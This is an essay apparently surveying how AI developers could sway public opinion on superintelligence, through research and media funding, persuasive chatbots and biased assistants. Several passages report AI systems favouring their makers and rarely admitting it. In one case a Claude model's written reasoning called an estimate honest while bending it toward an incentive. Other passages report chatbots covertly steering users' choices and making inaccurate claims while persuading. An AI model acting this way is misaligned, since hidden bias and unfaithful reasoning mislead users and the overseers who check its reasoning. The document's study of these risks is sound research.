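A funder's choice of topics can mislead people even when every finding is true. Coca-Cola paid for research on how inactivity causes obesity. The effect is real, but focusing on it draws attention away from sugar. An AI developer could fund excellent work on medical uses of AI and none on whether anyone should build superintelligence. Such work would meet the requirement that claims be true, but it would make the public less likely to hear the case against building superintelligence.

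Recipients of funding may censor themselves. A reporter may drop a story because the publisher's contract with a developer is up for renewal, even if the developer would never have complained. Canada's Vector Institute, an AI research centre, gets about a third of its money from industry. Abdalla and Abdalla found it largely quiet about ethical problems that its funders cause, though they accept that the funding may not be the reason. People who receive no money yet, such as students hoping for a job in industry, could also keep quiet to avoid offending a future employer. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of AI researchers at five top institutions move to industry.

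When a company gives researchers access or computing power, it only has to decide whom to let in. Before the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics to study how its platforms affected politics. Meta had to approve every experimental design, and an independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". It later emerged that Meta had used 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the time of the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting factories with air filters only while somebody measures the pollution. Researchers who study the most advanced AI systems depend on developers in much the same way, since few universities could afford to train such a system.

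### What happened with drugs and tobacco

Medicine has the best evidence on funding effects, because most reports of drug trials name the funder and many trials are similar enough to compare. Cochrane, an organisation known for careful reviews of medical research, reviewed 48 studies and found that industry-sponsored research was more likely to report that a treatment worked and less likely to find harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. A later Cochrane review, by Lundh and colleagues in 2017, combined 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials, and its results were much like those of earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

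*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of highly cited trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Bias may not explain all of the gap, since companies may pay for a trial alone when they are confident in the drug.

Funding doesn't always inflate results. In animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, independent researchers found larger benefits than industry-sponsored ones, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. The sponsored studies still reached favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), although with so few studies the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, funding affected how researchers described their results more than the results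 themselves.

The tobacco industry went further. In 1954 its companies ran a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with people who safeguard public health, and they set up a council to fund independent scientists. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent over $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this was good science, but most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. In at least one trial, jurors saw a list of the universities the council had supported. The industry's motives came out only through litigation in the 1990s.

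Abdalla and Abdalla use this history as a warning about tech companies, but they don't claim that tech companies have the same intentions as tobacco companies. They also concede that tech, unlike tobacco, has probably done more good than harm.

### Counting ties in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up computer science professors at four leading universities. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received money directly from large tech companies. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 32 of the 33 with known histories (97%) had some financial tie to these companies, but this broader measure counts even old internships and student fellowships. The histories of another 16 ethics researchers were unknown.

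Later counts give very different figures. Gnewuch and Ruas examined about 49,800 papers from ten top AI conferences and found that the share acknowledging industry funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that more than a third of the 2024 papers on language processing had an industry-affiliated author. The figures probably differ mainly because the first team counted grants and the second counted authors' employers.

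None of these counts shows that money changed anyone's conclusions. The closest evidence comes from research on social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Readers could have spotted a tie in only 20%. Ties were unusually common in papers on why users share false news, and few papers on how the platforms work had them. Papers with ties also got about twice as much attention, including from journalists and policymakers.

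The study can't show whether the money steered researchers towards certain topics or whether companies picked researchers who already preferred those topics. The difference may not matter much for public opinion, since people would hear more about users' mistakes than about platforms' designs either way.

A company could also affect the news by funding only a few academics. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites a finding that the ten most cited AI scholars take up 70% of the media space given to AI experts in the United States and Britain.

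### Does a licensing deal buy friendlier coverage?

The best test would compare an outlet's coverage of AI before and after a deal with coverage at similar outlets that signed nothing, but nobody seems to have published such a study. The comparison group would be essential because AI itself changed so much during these years. Favourable coverage today is weak evidence of influence, since most studies have found AI coverage positive overall, including some studies from before the first big deals in 2023.

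Researchers have instead measured how often chatbots cite the publishers. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) reports that pages from OpenAI's partners get 48% more citations in ChatGPT than pages from publishers without a deal. BuzzStream, another marketing company, found little correlation between deals and citations. Large publishers are more likely to get deals and to be worth citing, so the deals may not have caused the 48% difference. Citation counts also don't show whether an outlet's coverage of AI has become more favorable.

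Outlets that take developers' money have still criticised them. WIRED's owner, Condé Nast, has a deal with OpenAI, but WIRED exposed the influencer campaign by a group whose backers include OpenAI's president. When The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI, the magazine's technology editor called it "a devil's bargain" and its union said members were "deeply troubled", according to Nieman Lab.

Publishers, led by the New York Times, have also filed about a dozen claims against OpenAI since late 2023. Everything-PR's *The Publishers Who Took the Deal* points out that News Corp takes OpenAI's money while two News Corp subsidiaries sue Perplexity, another AI company. The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, argued that the magazine's deal with OpenAI made the New York Times more likely to win its case. Willison explains in *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* that such deals help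 establish a market for the articles.

But the lawsuits are mostly about copyright and payment. A publisher can demand more money from OpenAI and still welcome superintelligence. Refusing a deal also doesn't make an outlet neutral, because a publisher that is suing has an interest in making AI companies look bad.

Public opinion of AI worsened as this funding grew, which suggests that the money has not bought general approval. It might still have softened criticism or kept some questions out of the news. A poll on whether AI does more harm than good would not show whether stories had gone unreported.

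### Disclosure, firewalls and pooled funds

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, but researchers often neglect it. Of the 227 social media papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie recent enough that the journal's rules required reporting it. Even when a paper discloses its funding, policymakers can miss it. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it.

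Better enforcement would fix those failures but not the problem of selection, because a funding statement identifies who paid for a study but not which studies went unfunded. Disclosure also helps less when industry ties are so common that readers who want to avoid them have few papers left. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated the ties of editors and reviewers as well as authors, and concluded that only about one in five of the social media papers was free of industry links.

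Firewalls are meant to stop funders from interfering in the work they fund. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Buys TBPN*, OpenAI's agreement with TBPN lets the hosts choose their guests and make their own editorial decisions, and Altman wrote that he didn't expect them to "go any easier on us". Lehane told Semafor that the more people recognise the show as independent, "the more effective it's going to be". This gives OpenAI a reason to keep to the agreement, but it also means that OpenAI benefits from the show's independence.

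A firewall can block orders, but the hosts still know who pays them. Altman had also funded one host's first company in 2013, so he and the show were on good terms before the purchase. A better test would be whether TBPN keeps its budget after seriously damaging OpenAI's reputation. The separation between editorial and commercial work can also blur inside news organisations. Tani (2026) reported in *CEO’s podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic* that Thompson's podcast about AI, which appears in the "sponsored" part of The Atlantic's website, has caused friction at the magazine.

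Under pooled funding, several companies pay into a common fund and somebody else decides who gets the money, so a researcher who criticises one developer has less to fear from it. The tobacco industry's council was also a pooled fund, with distinguished scientists on its advisory board, but pooling did not help because the industry's lawyers kept control of who got the money. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped to found the Partnership on AI in 2016, and some of its nonprofit members likewise complained that they had no power in it.

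A fund with a truly independent board would do better. It should probably also accept money from donors who worry about AI safety, since they pay for journalism and research too. But even though developers compete with one another, they all want to be allowed to build superintelligence, and they could all stop contributing if the fund's research threatened that. A compulsory levy would keep them paying, but officials would then choose the board, and a government that wants superintelligence before China gets it has its own reasons to appoint people who agree.

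## How far can AI systems change people's views, and do everyday assistants favor their makers?

An AI developer can reach the public directly through its own assistant, whereas a developer that funds a newsroom or a university relies on other people to produce what the public reads. In experiments, AI systems instructed to persuade changed people's minds more than human experts did, though most of the change faded within a year. Researchers have also found that some assistants favour AI, or the company that made them, without being asked to persuade anyone.

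### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test of AI persuasion so far. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a person or an AI system, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

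AI had a persuasive effect of about 12.9 points. It beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite debaters by 4.6.

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, got about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After they lost, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which may have been due to chance.

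Among participants who initially opposed the position being argued for, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. AI may not have caused all of these changes, since someone who rates a proposal at 48 could easily rate it at 52 a few minutes later without hearing any argument. The 16.5-point gap between AI and the human persuaders is a better guide to AI's effect.

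AI's lead seems to have come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims closely predicted persuasion for both humans and AI.

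Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up. These are only correlations, because the researchers didn't vary accuracy at random. But they suggest that a campaign could make false claims, and so fail the first test of consent, without its audience noticing.

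Typing to strangers probably suits AI better than it suits people. The researchers also stopped participants from pasting in prepared text, which may have slowed the human persuaders. Debaters and canvassers might do better when speaking, or with people who know and trust them.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group. Canvassers raised it by only 6.6 pence, even though their firm had spent years raising money for the same charity. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when the sum is small.

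Most of these effects didn't last. In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

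This decay may have happened because people forgot the arguments or heard the other side, so it doesn't show that they thought the arguments over and rejected them. Still, if a developer won a majority for superintelligence this way, much of that majority could be gone a few months after the vote.

### What makes one AI system more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much the same team, compared ways of making AI more persuasive. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Several researchers on both studies work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

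| Change to the AI system | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 points |
| A second model that picks the reply most likely to persuade (freely available models only) | 2.3 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Arguments tailored to the individual | 0.4 points |

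Tailoring messages added the least to persuasiveness, although many people have worried that AI will tailor propaganda to each voter. The largest gain came from changes OpenAI made in post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from huge amounts of text. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size. A developer could therefore release a more persuasive assistant under the same name, and users might not notice the change.

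Smaller groups could also build persuasive systems. The reply-picking method raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points on average to the effect of commercial models.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination they could find would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, roughly twice the average.

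The errors were probably a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so developers might be able to build systems that are both persuasive and accurate. But even a perfectly accurate system could mislead people by leaving out the other side, and a voter would struggle to check 25 claims made in under ten minutes.

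Other work casts some doubt on how widely these findings apply. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four models the same instruction to use information. The instruction made Claude, Gemini and Grok slightly more persuasive but made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive. A method that works on one model may therefore fail on another, and a regulator couldn't judge a system's persuasive power from its instructions alone.

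### Advertisements, ballot measures and real campaigns

Chen and his co-authors also compared chatbots with a real campaign advertisement on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper college tuition. The advertisement raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points over a control group, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement in an earlier study. Claude was the most persuasive and Grok generally the least. None of the chatbots refused the task in this first experiment.

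The comparison slightly favors the chatbots, which typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, while the advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds. But chatbots would also have this advantage in a real campaign, since they can keep going for as long as someone is willing to read, and a campaign can buy only 30 seconds of a television viewer's time.

Chatbots can also sway people on candidates and ballot measures. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. In the three elections, they found larger effects than researchers usually find for video advertisements. On the ballot measure, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points after they talked with a chatbot that favoured it,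 according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. A chatbot that argued against the measure considerably reduced support among initial supporters.

Party loyalty decides which candidate many people choose, but it gave them less guidance on psychedelics. Superintelligence currently looks more like psychedelics, because it divides both parties. Most people also know little about it, and in the 2026 experiments AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue. A developer might therefore find it easier to sway a vote on superintelligence than a presidential election.

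PsyPost reports that the chatbots' effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. In all three countries, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary that Nature Asia (2025) quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI can spread such "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". If models have better information about one side's arguments on superintelligence, chatbots arguing for the other side could make more errors without anyone intending it.

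Real campaigns persuade people far less than these experiments might suggest. In a 2018 review of field experiments, Joshua Kalla, one of Chen's co-authors, and David Broockman concluded that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. An ordinary advertisement moved people by 13.5 points in the tuition experiment, but they were paid to watch it and gave their opinion straight afterwards. In a real campaign, they might be cooking dinner when it comes on, see the opponent's advertisement next, and vote three weeks later.

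If surveys greatly overstate how persuasive advertisements are, they probably overstate the effect of chatbots too. Some of the gap must come from the difference between choosing a president and having a view on tuition fees. But I trust the finding that chatbots persuade better than advertisements more than I trust the estimated size of either effect.

### From one conversation to a national vote

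A rough estimate of how much AI could shift public opinion multiplies three numbers:

*Shift in average opinion = share of the public reached × persuasive effect × share of the effect that lasts*

If a conversation shifts a person's view by 12.9 points and half of that shift lasts until the vote, a campaign that reaches 10% of the public moves average opinion by 0.10 × 12.9 × 0.5, or about 0.6 points. If it reaches 50%, average opinion moves by about 3.2 points. The follow-up studies suggest that assuming half the shift lasts is too high unless the conversations take place within a few weeks of the vote.

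| Time between conversation and vote | Share of effect left | Shift if 10% reached | Shift if 50% reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.3 points | 6.5 points |
| One month | About 40% | 0.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Ten months | 14% | 0.2 points | 0.9 points |

In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The ten-month figure comes from the 2026 study, which used different models, so the two figures don't show how a single effect fades over time. Still, on these numbers, a campaign would gain more by reaching 10% of the public just before the vote than by reaching 50% ten months earlier.

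The shares reached are pure assumptions and the weakest part of the estimate. Participants in the 2026 experiments had signed up for online studies and were paid about £12 an hour. In a typical conversation, they received six AI replies of almost 300 words each, or nearly 1,800 words of political argument. Few voters would read that much from a campaign without being paid. Those who would are probably more interested in politics than most, and may react differently.

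The formula also leaves out opposing campaigns. If opponents of superintelligence reached the same people with equally good chatbots, the two effects might largely cancel out. But opponents would probably have to use a developer's model or a weaker one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equal access, companies supplying persuasive AI could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

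The estimate would be too low if the effects of repeated conversations add up, but nobody knows yet whether they do. As with any persuasive effect, a shift of 1 point does not mean that 1% of voters changed sides.

People also dislike AI campaigning. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. The campaign disagreed with them and used either a human or an AI chatbot. People who read about the chatbot rated the contact more than half a point less acceptable on a seven-point scale, and rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower. They also said they were more likely to avoid campaigns in future.

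But they were just as willing to take part as people who read about a human campaigner. The penalty might therefore hurt a developer's reputation without reducing its reach. They were also reacting to an imagined conversation, and a real one might be more pleasant or more annoying than people expect.

The penalty gives campaigns a reason to hide their use of AI, although hiding it may not make their messages more persuasive. In research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, labelling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their effect. The developer of a popular assistant has a simpler way to reach people, because they already come to the assistant with questions.

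### Assistants that favour AI

An ordinary assistant isn't told to promote superintelligence, but its answers may still make AI look better than it is. For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models to list the five best things to study, invest in, work at or build a company around. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. This doesn't prove bias, since AI may be a good thing to study, and nobody knows how often it should appear. The questions also asked for the top or most promising options at the moment, which tends to invite fashionable answers.

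Their salary test is better because its answers can be checked. The researchers used US government records of about 2,000 jobs, matching AI jobs with others in the same occupation, state and industry. The models overestimated pay for both groups, by 11% for AI jobs and 3.5% for the others.

They then swapped the job titles and kept all other details the same. An AI title typically raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%, but the AI jobs in the matched pairs actually paid only 2.7% more.

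In a third test, the models overestimated the number of graduates from AI programmes by 28% more than the number from similar computing programmes. All 11 models were biased in the same direction on both salaries and graduate numbers.

This bias could arise without anyone planning it. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that models may learn to favour AI from their training text, and that training them to please users may strengthen the bias, but they didn't test either explanation. The findings are about jobs and degrees, so they don't show that assistants favour building superintelligence. An assistant that overrates careers in AI could still accurately describe the risk of losing control of AI.

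### Assistants that favour their makers

Assistants might also favour the company that made them. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested for this by asking models the same question and changing only the company it mentioned. In one version, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

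Some models may have read this as a question about whether the named company was a good investment, in which case the name should matter. A second question ruled out that reading by asking how likely it was that *any* company would reach AGI with language models. The user first quoted a tweet arguing that language models will not lead to AGI, with an AI company tagged at the end. Two Claude models gave more optimistic answers when the tweet tagged Anthropic, and Gemini was again less optimistic when it tagged Google.

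OpenAI's system was less neutral in another test. Coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks, graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT's, and OpenAI's agent did the opposite on one of two sets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's. So an assistant that treats its maker neutrally on one task may not do so on another.

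These results can't rank the companies. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so they were more likely to find Claude's biases than those of other models. They also describe many of the biases as small.

The assistants seldom admitted to being biased, which is perhaps the more serious finding. On the investment question, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said that the conflict had affected its estimate. In another test, a user asked for the number of spots on all the world's giraffes and added that an estimate below 40 million would send money to a good cause. In its written reasoning, Claude started at 54 million and worked down to 36 million while repeatedly calling the estimate honest. Someone who checked the reasoning for bias and believed it would have been wrongly reassured.

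This makes the disclosure test harder to apply. Most people who use Claude could find out that Anthropic makes it, just as they can see who paid for a labelled advertisement. But they can't see how the answer would have differed if another company had been involved. Betley and colleagues could detect the bias only by asking the same thing many times and comparing the answers, which ordinary voters won't do.

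### Steering that people don't notice

A company could also steer users on purpose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly designated a random fifth of the e-books in a real catalogue as "sponsored", then had 2,012 regular readers choose a book from it. When an ordinary search engine placed the sponsored books near the top, readers chose one 22% of the time, about what chance would produce. The figure was 27% when a chatbot only listed those books first, and 61% when it was instructed to promote them.

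The last two groups had the same chatbot and the same books, so the company's hidden instructions caused the difference between them. A company can rewrite such instructions in minutes. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. People noticed because the replies were so out of place, but a slight bias in answers to questions about AI would be much harder to spot.

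Few readers in the book experiment noticed the bias. When the chatbot promoted the sponsored books openly, 22% reported any bias. When it was also instructed to be subtle, only 15% did, but the share who chose a sponsored book fell from 61% to 41%. With a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand, 56% still chose one, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this drop from 61% was due to chance. If labels work no better in politics, disclosing a developer's interest in an answer may do little to reduce the answer's influence.

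Afterwards, readers could keep their book or take $1 instead, and about a third kept it. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had promoted books. Most of those who had kept their book therefore still chose it after learning how they had been influenced, much like the hypothetical campaign whose support stays at 55% after newspapers reveal who paid for it. But people have little reason to reconsider a free e-book, and they might react more strongly if they learned that an assistant had steered them on superintelligence.

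An assistant can even influence people who only want help with their writing. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to suggest text that favoured one side. Those people were more likely to take that side in their writing and in a survey afterwards. If this happens with letters to legislators, a developer's assistant could shift both the letters and their senders' opinions.

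### What would an assistant say about superintelligence?

None of these studies asked assistants whether anyone should build superintelligence. The closest evidence is a 2025 survey by Bojic and colleagues, which, according to Trabelsi and colleagues, found that language models expressed more positive attitudes towards AGI than people did. But someone can view AGI positively and still want it banned until it is safe, so even this survey is weak evidence of how assistants would answer questions about policy.

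Researchers could run a direct test using Betley and colleagues' method, asking an assistant whether a country should ban superintelligence and varying whether the question mentions the assistant's maker, a rival or no company. They could also compare how accurately it presents each side's arguments. This would detect an assistant that favours its maker, but it would miss a lean towards AI that doesn't depend on which company the question mentions. Comparing assistants from different developers might not reveal that lean either, since all 11 models in the salary test leaned the same way.

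Researchers would also have to decide what a neutral answer looks like. Giving each side three arguments is easy to check, but it would make the weaker case look stronger than it is. Matching the balance of public opinion would be worse, because a vote is supposed to measure that opinion.

Assistants could also leave voters better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that conversations with AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet themselves. The Californian experiment with a chatbot based on the official voter guide also had encouraging results. An assistant can address a voter's particular worries, and it can explain the case against superintelligence as thoroughly as the case for it. AI is persuasive because it packs in facts, and this could also make it a good teacher if the facts are right and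 come from both sides.

Whether voters would gain from using an assistant depends on what they would otherwise have read. Campaign mailers are often selective or misleading, so an assistant that makes a few errors could still be an improvement. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. But participants felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, so voters could not use that feeling to identify an accurate assistant.

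## Does using AI amount to consenting to it?

If using an AI assistant already counted as approval, a company wouldn't need the assistant to persuade anyone. The argument for counting it is that more than a billion people use AI products without being forced to, they keep coming back, and many of them pay, so the public has already approved of AI.

### Locke's traveller and Hume's sleeping passenger

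The English philosopher John Locke made a similar argument about governments. He thought they needed the consent of the people they governed, but hardly anybody formally agrees to a government. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he answered that people can consent tacitly, through what they do. In his view, anyone who uses any part of a country's territory agrees to obey its laws, even someone who only stays there for a week or travels on the highway.

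The argument from adoption treats using a chatbot as consent, much as Locke treated travelling on a country's highway as tacit consent to its government. But Locke's tacit consent covers less than an AI developer would need. His traveller has to obey the laws only while he is in the country, and doesn't become a member of the society by passing through. Likewise, a chatbot user might agree to the company's terms of use until they close their account, but that wouldn't commit them to whatever the company builds next.

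David Hume rejected the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its country in his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748). He wrote that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. Hume compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would have to leap into the ocean to get away, and who does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board. Hume thought that staying could imply consent only if people believed the matter depended on their choice.

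Some people use AI roughly as Hume's passenger boarded the ship, without knowing it. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they had. People who don't know whether they have used AI can't have approved of it by using it.

The argument is stronger for chatbots, since people usually have to seek them out and can stop using them without serious harm. But while Locke's traveller could escape a country's laws by going home, someone who cancels a subscription will still have to live with superintelligence if a company builds it.

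### What customers pay for

A customer might pay for a chatbot to get help with emails, but the company can spend that money on developing a more capable system, and customers can't buy the chatbot without contributing to that development. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), a commentary on a conservative website. Its costs therefore used up everything customers paid, though these figures don't show how much went into building more capable AI.

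A driver who buys petrol can oppose the oil company's plan to drill in a nature reserve. The driver arguably bears a little responsibility for the drilling, and some people boycott companies for that reason. But helping to pay for something is different from authorising it, particularly when it affects other people. A chatbot subscriber can accept a risk for themselves but not for a neighbour who has never used one.

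### Why people use products they wish did not exist

A person can also use a product every day and want it gone. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. They then repeated the question, but said they would also ask the other participants at the student's university to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants at their university, including themselves, to deactivate.

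The researchers could hold students to their answers. They drew a payment at random and offered it only to students whose earlier answers suggested they would accept it, so a student who exaggerated could miss out on a deal they wanted.

| Average among current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when others are also asked to | $39 | $37 |
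| Amount they would pay for all participants to quit | $24 | $6 |

The average TikTok user wanted to be paid $55 to quit alone but would have paid $24 to have everyone quit. These answers are consistent because users who wanted the platforms gone most often said they stayed for fear of missing out, and there is less to miss once everyone has left. Bursztyn and his co-authors call this a product market trap. People without accounts would have paid even more than users to shut the platforms down. Someone looking only at how much the students used TikTok would have concluded that they were glad it existed.

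The averages don't show how much users disagreed. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence, so a majority of them might have voted to keep it. The students also had to imagine a shutdown that might never happen. In an earlier version of the research, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues' *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the researchers told students that the shutdown would go ahead only if two-thirds of their university signed up. Students asked about Instagram put the chance of this at about 45%.

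The students weren't simply hostile to technology. When the researchers asked about maps apps, only 5% preferred a world without them.

Chatbots probably fall somewhere between maps and TikTok. A cook who asks for a recipe gets the same help whether or not the neighbours use a chatbot. But a student whose classmates all use one for their essays may fall behind without one, and so may a translator whose competitors now work twice as fast. Bursztyn and his co-authors didn't test chatbots, but their method would suit a university course. Researchers could ask students how much they would need to be paid to give up chatbots for a term by themselves, and then how much they would pay to have the whole course give them up.

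### How refusal becomes more expensive

Habit is the mildest form of dependence. Pew Research Center found that the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, and that about a quarter of adults now use them every day. Most of these people could probably stop within a week if they had a good reason.

Employees have less choice. Pew found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026 in which 32% of workers, including half of those with a college degree, said they used AI on the job. If a firm has cut the staff who used to do a job by hand, its remaining employees can't refuse AI on their own, and the firm would have to hire people before it could stop using AI.

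People can depend on AI investment without using AI. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) put the industry at about 3.6% of the US economy and its investment for 2026 at almost $1 trillion. Builders, electricians and chipmakers earn some of that money, and pension funds hold shares in the companies. If a fund has 20% of its money in AI companies and their shares fall by half, the fund loses 10% of its value, and a worker with $100,000 saved in it loses $10,000, whether or not they use AI.

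Governments depend on the investment too, because growth brings in taxes and wins elections. A JP Morgan analysis cited by Quartz found that tech companies' spending on data centres and equipment had helped US output grow by 1.1%. OpenAI's chief executive has offered the US government a 5% stake in the company, according to Townhall. If the government accepted, any rule that made OpenAI less valuable would cost it money.

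A carefully written ban on superintelligence would not affect existing chatbots, so people and firms could keep using the AI they already have. Savers might still lose money. When Anthropic offered its shares to the public, its reported valuation of $2 trillion was about 60 times its annualized revenue in early 2026. Investors who pay that much must expect the business to grow far larger, and some are presumably counting on far more capable AI. Their shares could fall as soon as a ban looked likely.

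Some members of Congress are trying to limit this dependence. On 29 October 2026, Representatives Maxine Waters and Greg Casar, who leads the House effort to ban superintelligence, joined 11 other House Democrats in introducing a resolution against bailing out AI companies. It says Congress must refuse "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to companies facing collapse because of trouble in the AI market, and must instead help the people harmed, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution in the Senate.

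The resolution is about a market crash, but it would also help keep refusal possible. A company that expects a rescue has less reason to avoid growing so large that its failure would damage the whole economy. Workers and retirees who expect help may also be less afraid of a ban. But the resolution isn't binding, and opposing bailouts is easy before a crash. Quartz reported that even the White House opposed them. Casar wanted a vote early in the next Congress if Democrats won control, which they did. Lawmakers might still change their minds once pensions started to fall.

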